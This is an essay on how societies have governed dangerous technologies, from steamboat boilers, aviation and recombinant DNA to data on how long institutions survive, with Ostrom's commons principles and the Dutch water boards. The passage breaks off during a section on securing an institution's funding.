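Deaths fell by three-quarters in the first five years under the new law, although traffic grew by almost half. They rose again at the end of the decade because each explosion killed more people, not because explosions became more frequent. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports over 700 deaths in seven explosions in the eight months before the law. That is hard to reconcile with these estimates, which put deaths on the western rivers at 238 for all of 1852.

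The 1852 law was only partly responsible for the fall. Langlois and colleagues found that explosions per person-mile had been declining since the 1820s, and that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on the trend. Shortly before 1852, boats also began to carry a separate pump that could feed the boiler at the dock, which addressed the most common cause of explosions. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the 1852 law. The actual rate was less than a quarter of that estimate in 1853 and a little under three-fifths of it in 1860. Their evidence supports Burke on the 1852 law, but not his account of an unregulated system that was making no progress.

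The inspectors also made mistakes. In the 1850s the Treasury pressed boats to install the Evans safety guard, which had a metal alloy that was supposed to melt and set off an alarm when the boiler overheated. Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 boats, roughly half the western fleet, had one by the middle of the decade. The alloy was unreliable, so the alarm went off constantly or didn't work. Engineers resisted the guards, which disappeared in the early 1860s. Pressure limits worked little better, since crews usually ran boilers at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch and inspectors were content if they could hold them to 170.

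#### Insurers and the engineers' code

In April 1865 the Sultana, an inspected boat with a recently patched boiler, exploded near Memphis with over 2,000 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers going home from prison camps. More than 1,100 died. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, according to *Are you in danger from boiler explosions?* (2017), a blog post on the history of regulation.

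The company sold insurance together with regular inspection. It had to pay if an insured boiler exploded, so it had a reason to find cracks before they caused an explosion and to refuse boilers it did not trust. The $5 inspector of 1838 had the opposite incentive. But insurance could not protect people from uninsured boilers, and the federal service covered only boats. By 1869, according to Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*, there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and government inspection of land boilers was so poor that it hardly existed. Hartford's records for 1897 show 365 explosions.

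A boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. According to Design World, the state then had engineers write detailed boiler rules, which became law in 1908. Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a common code, dated 1914 and adopted early in 1915, over opposition from parts of the industry.

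The code turned the judgement that a boiler was strong enough into a calculation that anyone could check:

maximum pressure = (strength of the metal × plate thickness × seam efficiency) / (radius × factor of safety)

Seam efficiency is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the strength of the solid plate. The factor of safety, normally 5 for a new boiler, is the bursting pressure divided by the pressure allowed. A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. If the iron could bear 45,000 pounds per square inch and the seams were 60 per cent as strong as the plate, the boiler would burst at about 320 pounds per square inch, and the code would have allowed 64 pounds. Crews running at 175 to 200 pounds had a factor of safety below two, even before rust and patches reduced it.

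States and cities adopted the code one after another, and insurers' inspectors checked boilers against it. Explosions became rare even as pressures rose far above those in river steamboats. The work has continued because engineers adopt new metals, welding replaced rivets, and boilers still corrode.

### How aviation learns from crashes

Aviation needed international rules almost from the start, because an airliner can cross several countries in a day. Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO sets minimum standards, and a country that departs from them must notify the others. Members accept each other's licences and safety certificates when these meet the standards. A French inspector therefore doesn't have to fully examine a Japanese aircraft every time it lands in Paris, but French passengers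 depend on how well Japan enforces the standards.

When an aircraft crashes, the country where it happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft may take part. ICAO's rules state that the investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. People who fear prison or bankruptcy have a reason to hide what happened. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates but doesn't write the rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does both. Courts may not use the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. Prosecutors can still open a separate case, and in some countries they often do, which makes witnesses more cautious.

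Aviation regulators also collect reports of incidents that did no harm, so that they can find faults before they cause a crash. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misread an approach chart and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

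Once investigators have identified a fault, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or change something on every aircraft of that type by a deadline. If the work isn't done by then, the aircraft is not allowed to fly. Other countries normally issue the same order, so a crack found in Texas can lead to repairs in Nairobi within weeks.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has measured airline safety for decades. He counts passenger deaths per boarding because most of the danger comes at take-off and landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one. The table combines figures from two MIT News pages.

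| Period | Boardings per passenger death, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of 39 in about fifty years, and Fortune (2025) reports Barnett's finding that the pace of improvement did not slow. The risk varies widely between countries and is still far greater in the group with the weakest records, though it roughly halved there too in the latest period. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts also contributed to the fall, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the rules.

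Airline deaths vary greatly from year to year. Accidents killed seven people in 2017, when scheduled flights carried four billion passengers (Barnett 2019, *Airline Safety*). ICAO counted 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024. In 2025, a collision near Washington and the crash of an Air India jet at Ahmedabad killed 289 passengers, or about one for every 17 million of that year's roughly five billion boardings. Counting smaller crashes raises the figure somewhat, to around the average risk for 2018–22, so 2025 was a bad year by recent standards but doesn't show that the long improvement has ended.

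### The 737 MAX

The average for 2018–22 includes two crashes of a new model, the Boeing 737 MAX, built by an experienced manufacturer and certified by the world's most experienced regulator. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. In its safety analysis, the company assumed that a crew would recognise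 the problem and respond correctly within seconds.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and the manufacturer's staff usually know the design best, so it authorises some of them to approve work on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing. The employees still answered to Boeing managers, who wanted the 737 MAX to catch up with a rival Airbus model and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training. An alarming description of MCAS, the plane's new automatic flight-control software, would have put that promise at risk. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the agency relied on an assessment of the earlier, weaker version.

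Aviation's usual methods began to work after the first 737 MAX crash, but too slowly. Within days the FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond if the nose was pushed down, though it didn't name the MCAS software. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that without a permanent fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came before Boeing had finished. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries did so before the FAA. The mutual trust behind the Chicago Convention had broken down, and foreign regulators made their own checks before they let the aircraft return to service.

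The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't overpower the pilot. The FAA required simulator training for pilots and let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. A law passed the following month requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, forbids managers to interfere with those employees, and makes manufacturers disclose safety-critical systems. Congress kept delegation because ending it would have required a much bigger FAA, which would have had to compete with Boeing for the same engineers.

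These reforms covered design more than manufacture. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because factory workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production and sent more inspectors to the factory. In September 2025 it gave Boeing back part of the authority to certify finished aircraft. An excellent safety record makes close supervision look wasteful, so regulators will probably have to decide again how much to delegate.

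### The recombinant DNA pause

Boiler and aircraft rules mostly followed disasters, but in the early 1970s biologists acted before one had happened. They had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes could escape and spread cancer, or that their experiments might make a germ resistant to antibiotics.

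In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments and to match the precautions for the rest to their estimated danger. Precautions could be physical, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

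The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into official guidelines in June 1976. Scientists had a strong reason to obey, because the NIH paid for most of their work and could withdraw the money. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* argues that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of what followed. On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A review board of local citizens then met twice a week through the autumn, questioned the scientists, and proposed stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections. The city adopted them in February 1977. Companies knew the rules, residents had helped to write them, and Cambridge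 became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The rules evidently did not drive firms away, though the city's universities would have attracted them in any case.

#### How the rules became looser

The guidelines were strict at first because nobody knew how large the danger was. Scientists then tried to measure it. In one experiment, they inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory. The engineered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other researchers tried to establish the standard laboratory strain of E. coli in the human gut, but it rarely survived more than a few days.

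The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Committees at each institution continued to review the rest. Evidence from the tests supported the change, though impatience may also have played a part, since biologists wanted to get on with their work and companies wanted products. Decades of experiments in thousands of laboratories have caused no known epidemic.

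#### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg later defended this as the only way to reach agreement in three and a half days. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet government was then building a vast secret weapons programme that would use the new methods. The participants also said little about who would own the technology or about the deliberate release of engineered organisms.

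Critics have also long objected that the people who wanted to do the research decided which of its dangers counted, and treated the public as an audience to reassure. The programme for the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 included weapons, environmental release and artificial intelligence, and the organisers invited more people from outside science. Some critics still thought that a meeting of invited experts was the wrong way to make decisions that affect everyone. The example of the Cambridge board partly supports them, because its members had no training in the subject and still produced rules that worked.

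### When one failure is too many

With boilers, aircraft and recombinant DNA, people could gather evidence about the danger without causing more harm than society could bear. Boiler inspectors and air accident investigators could learn from failures because they were frequent enough to study and small enough to survive. On the western rivers there were 69 boiler explosions in the five years to 1852, each of which left wreckage and witnesses, and none threatened the country. The disaster feared from recombinant DNA never came, so biologists learned by attempting the dangerous experiment on a small scale in a sealed room, where it would have harmed only mice.

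Learning from failures works only if society survives them, and the harm it involves depends on how many are needed. If each failure led to a fix that removed a tenth of the remaining risk, it would take 44 failures to reduce the risk to a hundredth of its original level. If each fix removed half the remaining risk, it would still take seven.

People can learn some of these lessons from near misses, as the TWA case shows, and governments have learned from nuclear close calls in the same way. But someone has to recognise a near miss and report it, and it shows only how far that chain of events went. Engineers can also test the parts of a system and calculate the risk of the whole. Aviation regulators already rely on such analysis. They want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and confirming that rate by experience would take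 some three billion hours without such a failure. The analysis of MCAS was wrong about how pilots would respond, and two crashes exposed the error. Where even one failure would be catastrophic, a similar error might stay hidden until that failure happened.

The biologists stopped first, began again under strict rules, and relaxed them only as evidence arrived. That order seems better suited to such dangers than the boilermakers'. It depended on few laboratories having mastered the technique, most of them needing money from the same public agencies, and the danger being testable in parts. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise. Researchers can study many of the separate molecules safely, but they would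 have to make the organism before they could repeat the mouse experiment.

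## How long do institutions last?

Boiler codes and aviation rules protect people only while someone enforces them. Managing a danger for a century therefore requires an organisation that lasts that long, or a series of successors that take over its work. Historians and social scientists have measured how long several kinds of institution last by listing as many as they could find and recording when each began and ended.

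### International organisations

Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 international organisations with at least three member states, a permanent office, a budget and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within 20 years. This average understates how long a new organisation is likely to last, because it leaves out the 343 that were still operating.

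For the oldest organisations, survival over a century can be counted directly. Governments founded 48 organisations between 1815 and 1914, and 14 were still operating in 2015, so at least 29 per cent lasted a hundred years. With so few cases, the underlying chance of lasting that long could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 43 per cent.

That century included two world wars, and organisations ended at a much higher rate in some decades than in others. About 19 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1910s, 25 per cent in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, but only 5 per cent in the 1980s. An organisation facing the average risk had a 43 per cent chance of surviving the first three of those decades. It would have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten decades like the 1980s.

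Organisations with members all over the world were much less likely to end than regional ones, and European bodies were about seven times as likely as global ones to end in a given year. Technical and scientific bodies were among the safest. The International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874) still set standards that nearly every country needs. Security organisations seem to have had the highest risk. A body that governs a dangerous technology may therefore be less safe than other technical bodies, because its daily work is technical but its purpose is security. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that size also helps, with major organisations ending at considerably lower rates than minor ones, although 21 major ones have ended since 1815.

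Members can also withdraw. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014. It reports that one member's exit may not affect how long an organisation lasts, but several exits raise the risk that it will end. The exit of a region's dominant power can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation.

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and the same month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international bodies. It is too early to tell whether any of these organisations will close as a result. The finding about dominant powers may not apply to WHO, which is a worldwide organisation and had relied heavily on American money. WHO inspectors still visited the smallpox laboratory in Atlanta that spring, so at least this part of its work in the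 United States continued.

### Names that outlast their work

An organisation can still exist after it has stopped doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and found that about 52 per cent were functioning, about 10 per cent were essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which persist in name but show little activity. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed its activities only in 2012.

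By these figures, 58 per cent of the economic organisations that still exist are functioning. If the same share of the oldest international organisations were functioning, a new one would have about a 17 per cent chance of still functioning after a century. This is a rough extrapolation, since nobody has shown that the share is the same for other kinds of organisation or at greater ages.

Gray found that organisations tended to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy independently. The influence may run both ways, because active organisations also find it easier to recruit. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, so that governments can tell a temporary lull from real decline.

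Gray also notes that some organisations drop their original task and survive by taking on new ones. If a weapons inspectorate turned into a trade promotion office, a list of surviving organisations would still include it, even though it no longer inspected weapons.

A function can also outlive its organisation. In 1902 governments founded a secretariat to standardise the names of drugs. It had only nine members when the First World War broke out, and its work soon stopped. Others revived the effort between the wars, and WHO eventually took it over. Of the 218 international organisations that ended, 61 had a formal successor and 40 merged into another body, so at least some of the work probably continued in nearly half the cases. Counting all of these as survivals would reduce the share that ended from 39 to 21 per cent.

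### Constitutions

A law that regulates a technology depends on the constitution behind it. In their book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. In a working paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), they identified ambitious leaders as a major threat and found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions.

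A constitution is most at risk while it is fairly young. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post about the book, reports that the yearly risk of a constitution ending peaks at about 27 in 1,000 when it is 15 years old and falls to about 20 in 1,000 by the age of 50. These numbers don't quite fit the 19-year figure, because even if the risk were at its peak every year, half of all constitutions would still be in force after 25 years.

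Estimates of a constitution's chance of lasting a century vary with the method. If constitutions ended at a constant rate, with half gone after 19 years, about 3 per cent would last a hundred years. The hazard curve gives about 12 per cent, assuming that the rate averages 2 per cent a year up to age 15 and stays at 2 per cent after age 50. The Local, a news site, reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of some 900 constitutions had reached 100. That is under 2 per cent, but many of the others are still in force and less than a century old.

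Norway's constitution, one of the 14, dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to the ease of changing it. Flexibility may keep a constitution in force, but it does less to preserve its provisions.

### Does age make an institution safer?

Suppose three kinds of organisation each have an even chance of lasting their first 50 years. For the first kind, the hazard rate (the risk of ending at a given age) is constant, so an organisation that reaches 50 has an even chance of reaching 100. For the second, the rate rises in proportion to age, and a 50-year-old organisation has only a 12.5 per cent chance of reaching 100. For the third, the rate halves each time age quadruples, and the chance is 75 per cent.

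International organisations seem to be most at risk in their first 30 years, and their survival seems to stabilise at about age 50, although few are old enough to be certain of this. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has therefore passed the years that are normally riskiest.

The average failure rate of a group can fall even if no member becomes safer. Imagine 100 strong organisations with a 0.5 per cent risk of failure each year and 100 weak ones with a 5 per cent risk. After 50 years, about 78 strong ones and 8 weak ones remain. The average annual risk has fallen from 2.75 to about 0.9 per cent, but only because most of the weak ones have gone. Still, an organisation's survival for 50 years suggests that it is one of the strong ones.

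#### Empires and premodern states

Two studies found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 empires, which lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the test with 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average.

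Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result using the statistical methods that medical researchers use to study human deaths. They found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Their main dataset covers 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). A second dataset of 291 polities showed a similar pattern, according to a summary on the website Resilience.

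The larger number of cases and the agreement between two datasets favour Scheffer and colleagues. With only 41 lifespans, Arbesman could easily have missed a gradual rise. Ciliberti had more, but he estimated the average lifespan from the same data he was testing, which makes a constant rate easier to accept. The studies also cover different things, because a state counts as an empire only after it has conquered others. Lifespans also depend on when researchers decide each one ended. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires count as one, while every Chinese dynasty counts separately, and such choices can change a lifespan by centuries.

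Scheffer and colleagues suggest several causes of ageing, including environmental damage, growing inequality and increasing complexity. They think these may still matter today, but their data cannot show whether modern states, with their censuses, central banks and written laws, age in the same way.

#### Companies

Companies do much of the daily work of safety, but they are usually short-lived. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured each company's lifespan from its first reported sales to its last. The risk that a company would stop reporting sales was roughly the same whatever its age or line of business, and about half of any group of companies stopped within a decade.

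Using American and British data that included start-ups, Richmond and Roehner's *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) found instead that the hazard falls until a company is 20 to 30 years old and then rises. The two studies may differ partly because Daepp and colleagues begin counting when a company is listed, by which time many weak start-ups have already failed.

Most of the disappearances were not failures. Mergers and takeovers accounted for 45 per cent of them, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. If a company that guards a waste site is sold, the new owner may keep the same guards, or may decide that the site costs too much.

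### Famous survivors and fallen empires

People who want to build a lasting institution naturally study the ones that have lasted, but survivors alone can't show which features helped them last. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese company founded in AD 578, was often called the oldest in the world until it went into liquidation in 2006. Thousands of forgotten firms may have shared its family ownership or its trade of building temples and still closed within a generation. If half of all companies disappear every ten years, about one in a thousand will last a century by luck alone, though its owners will probably attribute its success to something else.

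The same mistake is possible with failures. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one curve to the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. In their model, an empire's territory grows each year at the rate

growth rate = r × (1 − e^(αt))

where t is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), r sets the speed of expansion, and α measures how fast the burden of administration grows. The rate is positive before the peak and negative afterwards, so every empire in the model has to decline. All 14 had also lost most of their territory in reality, so the good fit can't show that decline is inevitable.

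Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses, which they thought were probably due to how the data were recorded. One was a 90 per cent fall in Portugal's territory between 1820 and 1822. But Portugal did lose Brazil in 1822, and anyone relying on an institution needs to know about losses that abrupt.

### The chance of lasting a century

| Institution | Chance of lasting 100 years | Basis |
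|---|---|---|
| International organisation | At least 29% | Count of the 48 founded by 1914 |
| National constitution | 3–12% | Extrapolated from the 19-year median or the hazard curve |
| Empire | 63–71% | Calculated from average lives of 220 and 298 years, assuming a constant rate |
| Listed company | 0.005–0.3% | Extrapolated from 60 years of data |

The estimate for companies is the least reliable. Daepp and colleagues extrapolated from a hazard of about 10 per cent a year, which gives a company 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting a century. Another of their estimates, 5.8 per cent, raises this to 1 in 330. Both rates describe the first few decades reasonably well, but over a hundred years their results differ by a factor of almost 70. Daepp and colleagues also acknowledge that some companies are known to have lasted for centuries, which would be practically impossible at a constant 10 per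 cent.

The figure for empires probably overstates how long states in general last, because a state that collapsed early had little time to become an empire. The count of international organisations is the most relevant to how long a regulator might last, since it covers bodies with offices, budgets and limited tasks.

### When several bodies must last

Managing a technology usually takes more than one organisation. Suppose a treaty needs one body to inspect factories, another to analyse samples and a third to act against violators. If each has an 80 per cent chance of lasting the century, independently of the others, the chance that all three last is 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

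Suppose that any one of three bodies could do the whole job, as any one of three archives can preserve a map of buried waste. The arrangement then fails only if all three end, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

An 80 per cent chance is optimistic, since only 29 per cent of early international organisations lasted. At that rate, the chance that all three institutions last falls to 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one lasts falls to 64 per cent.

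The three bodies are also unlikely to fail independently, because a single war or financial crisis can end many organisations at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a war that would end all three, and each still has an 80 per cent chance of surviving overall. The chance that at least one survives is then 90 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if they failed independently. The chance that all three survive rises from 51 to 63 per cent, because their failures tend to happen together. Keeping the bodies far apart reduces the risk that one event ends them all.

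Replacing failed bodies also helps. If each body has an 80 per cent chance of lasting, and governments have an even chance of replacing it in time if it fails, its work has a 90 per cent chance of continuing. The treaty that needs all three functions then has a 73 per cent chance of keeping them. The time available to replace a body depends on the danger, and may be years for frozen arsenic but only days for a cooling pool.

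## What would an institution need to govern a technology for a century?

To govern a dangerous technology well for a century, an institution would have to detect breaches, revise its rules, keep its funding, pass on know-how, resist capture by the companies it regulates, keep the consent of the people it binds, and survive the loss of an important member. Some of the best evidence on how to do this comes from communities of farmers and herders that have managed shared land and water for longer than most states have existed.

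### What villages can teach states

Pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals are common-pool resources. Each user gains by taking more, but the resource is depleted if everyone does. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined communities that had managed such resources themselves for periods ranging from 100 to more than 1,000 years. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him an incentive to enforce the rule.

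Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, adds evidence from laboratory experiments. Anonymous players take too much from a shared resource when they cannot talk to each other, but they take less once they can talk, even though nothing enforces their agreements.

Ostrom found eight principles behind the successful cases. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) examined how well they apply to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. The table draws partly on his analysis.

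| Ostrom's principle | In a village | Among states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows the pasture and who may use it | Stern finds boundaries meaningless for something like the atmosphere |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Törbel's limit depends on winter hay | Conditions vary too much for one detailed set of rules |
| Most users help make the rules | They can meet in one room | There are billions of users, and some are not born yet |
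| Monitors answer to the users | The monitor is a neighbour | Governments try to control who inspects them |
| Penalties start small and grow | A small fine, then a larger one | Few countries can punish a powerful one |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's farmers hold a water court every Thursday | There is no common political system |
| Higher authorities let users make rules | The state leaves the village alone | No government stands above the states |
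| Layers of organisation | Canal groups belong to a river-wide body | Treaties rely on national regulators, who rely on companies |

Stern concludes that most of the principles still apply as goals, though this doesn't mean anyone knows how to achieve them. He adds four of his own: invest in science, combine it with broad public deliberation, plan for the institution itself to change, and use several kinds of institution, including private ones.

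Of the ways villages manage shared land, learning by trial and error transfers least well to global technologies. Villagers who overgraze a pasture can let it recover within a generation or copy the next valley's rules, but there is only one planet to experiment on. A country that uses a risky technology may also keep the profits while its neighbours or later generations bear the damage, whereas a family that ruins Törbel's pasture loses its own grazing.

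*Governing the Commons* is still relevant to states. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the underlying problem has much the same logic locally and globally. The comparison between villages and states works best for technologies that only a few governments control, such as nuclear weapons, which nine states have. Most villages have more households than that.

### The Dutch water boards

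The Dutch water boards began as village arrangements and became part of a modern state. From the 12th and 13th centuries, landowners in the low-lying west formed boards to maintain their shared dykes. Each owner had to look after a stretch of dyke, which the board inspected on fixed dates. If he neglected it, the board had the repairs done and charged him, often twice what they cost. Under the "law of the spade", an owner who could not maintain his stretch stuck his spade in the dyke and gave up his land to whoever pulled it out.

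The boards now look after most dykes, control water levels and treat waste water. They levy their own taxes, which cover about 95 per cent of their spending, so they do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year. Voters elect most board members every four years, though farmers and nature organisations still have reserved seats. Because the task is narrow, it is fairly easy to see whether a board is doing its job, and a failure can flood the people whose taxes fund it.

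Even so, the system failed badly on the night of 31 January 1953, when a storm broke through dykes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Engineers had warned for years that many dykes were too low, but the war and its aftermath had used up the money, and many of the boards responsible were tiny. After the flood, the national government took charge of closing off most of the estuaries, and small boards merged into larger ones that could afford engineers. The number of boards has fallen from about 2,600 in 1950 to 21 today.

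The work of water management has therefore lasted far longer than the individual boards. But its thousand-year history includes land that people failed to defend, which makes the case less encouraging. In 1421 a storm flooded a large polder south of Dordrecht, where neglect and political quarrels had weakened the dykes, and much of the land was never recovered.

Success has also led people to take their safety for granted, a attitude the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found in 2014 even as it praised Dutch water management. Only about 24 per cent of voters took part in the 2008 water board elections, which were held by post. The government later moved the vote to the same day as the provincial elections, and turnout rose above 50 per cent.

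### Seven requirements

#### Detecting breaches

People are more likely to follow a rule if they expect others to notice violations. Monitoring takes the least effort when the monitors are already present and would lose from a violation. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers take water in turn, so the next farmer is waiting at the gate when his neighbour's time runs out.

Monitoring fails when the party under inspection controls the evidence. Whaling countries set catch limits from 1946, but until 1972 the only inspectors aboard the factory ships came from the fleet's own country. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 and left roughly 179,000 of them out of their reports, according to the biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham. Other whaling countries therefore negotiated limits using false figures. A technology inspectorate needs some measurements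 it can collect without the operator's help or permission.

#### Revising the rules

Most governments write a rule and return to it only after a disaster or a political fight. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes an alternative, planned adaptation, in which officials commit in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and arrange for new evidence to be ready when they do.

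McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for reviewing old rules and found that only five both gathered new evidence and changed rules in response. These covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Six others were promises of regular reviews, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

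Air pollution regulation was the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for the main pollutants every five years. The limit for airborne particles first covered visible soot and dust. After studies linked smaller particles to more harm, the EPA changed the limit to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5. Congress also paid for ten years of research timed to inform the coming reviews.

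The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. The process also depends on a committee of outside scientists who check the evidence, and in January 2025 the agency's new leadership dismissed every member of that committee.

Outsiders had imposed planned adaptation on the agency in every case where McCray and colleagues could trace its origin. Officials told them that reopening old rules used up a budget already too small for writing new ones, and a regulator that changes its mind can look weak. The Dutch dykes show that planned adaptation can also work outside the United States, and *Lessons of the Past* (Oye 2016) lists them among the exemplary cases. Dutch law sets a maximum chance of flooding for each stretch of dyke, and the manager of each stretch must check it against that standard at least every twelve years.

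Sardo and colleagues at Karlsruhe describe four elements of long-term governance, which cover more than revising single rules. Reflexivity means re-examining a policy's aims and assumptions, and any harm it causes. Anticipation means working through several possible futures and repeating the exercise as conditions change. Adaptation means adjusting decisions while keeping the ability to act. Deliberation means consulting people with different outlooks and testing ideas in pilot projects. An EPA review is strong on adaptation but does not re-examine the basic aim. The framework gives less attention to practical matters such as who pays and who trains the next inspectors.

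An international body has a harder task, because its members must agree before it can change a rule. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, identifies three conditions that make a strong response to a new technology more likely:

- Most countries stand to gain from a common rule, so that agreement does not require clear losers.
- Existing rules already indicate how to treat the technology, as nuclear safety agreements do for a new type of reactor.
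- Governments share a clear idea of what the technology is and what it does.

If these conditions are weak, members may do nothing, and the old rules gradually stop mattering as the world changes. Rabitz calls this drift. In the last chapter of the same book, *Conclusions and Outlook* (Rabitz 2023), he judges most international responses to new environmental technologies deficient. The exceptions were mainly cases where a technology fitted existing rules well. The Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits quickly partly because the chemicals were already on its list.

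#### Secure money

A tax or fee that goes straight to the institution, like the water boards' taxes, protects it from yearly budget fights. The American nutrition reviews had no such source of income. The National Institutes of Health paid their core costs until 1995. Since then, McCray and colleagues report, organisers have had to find sponsors for each review, so reviews that were held about every five years now happen only occasionally.

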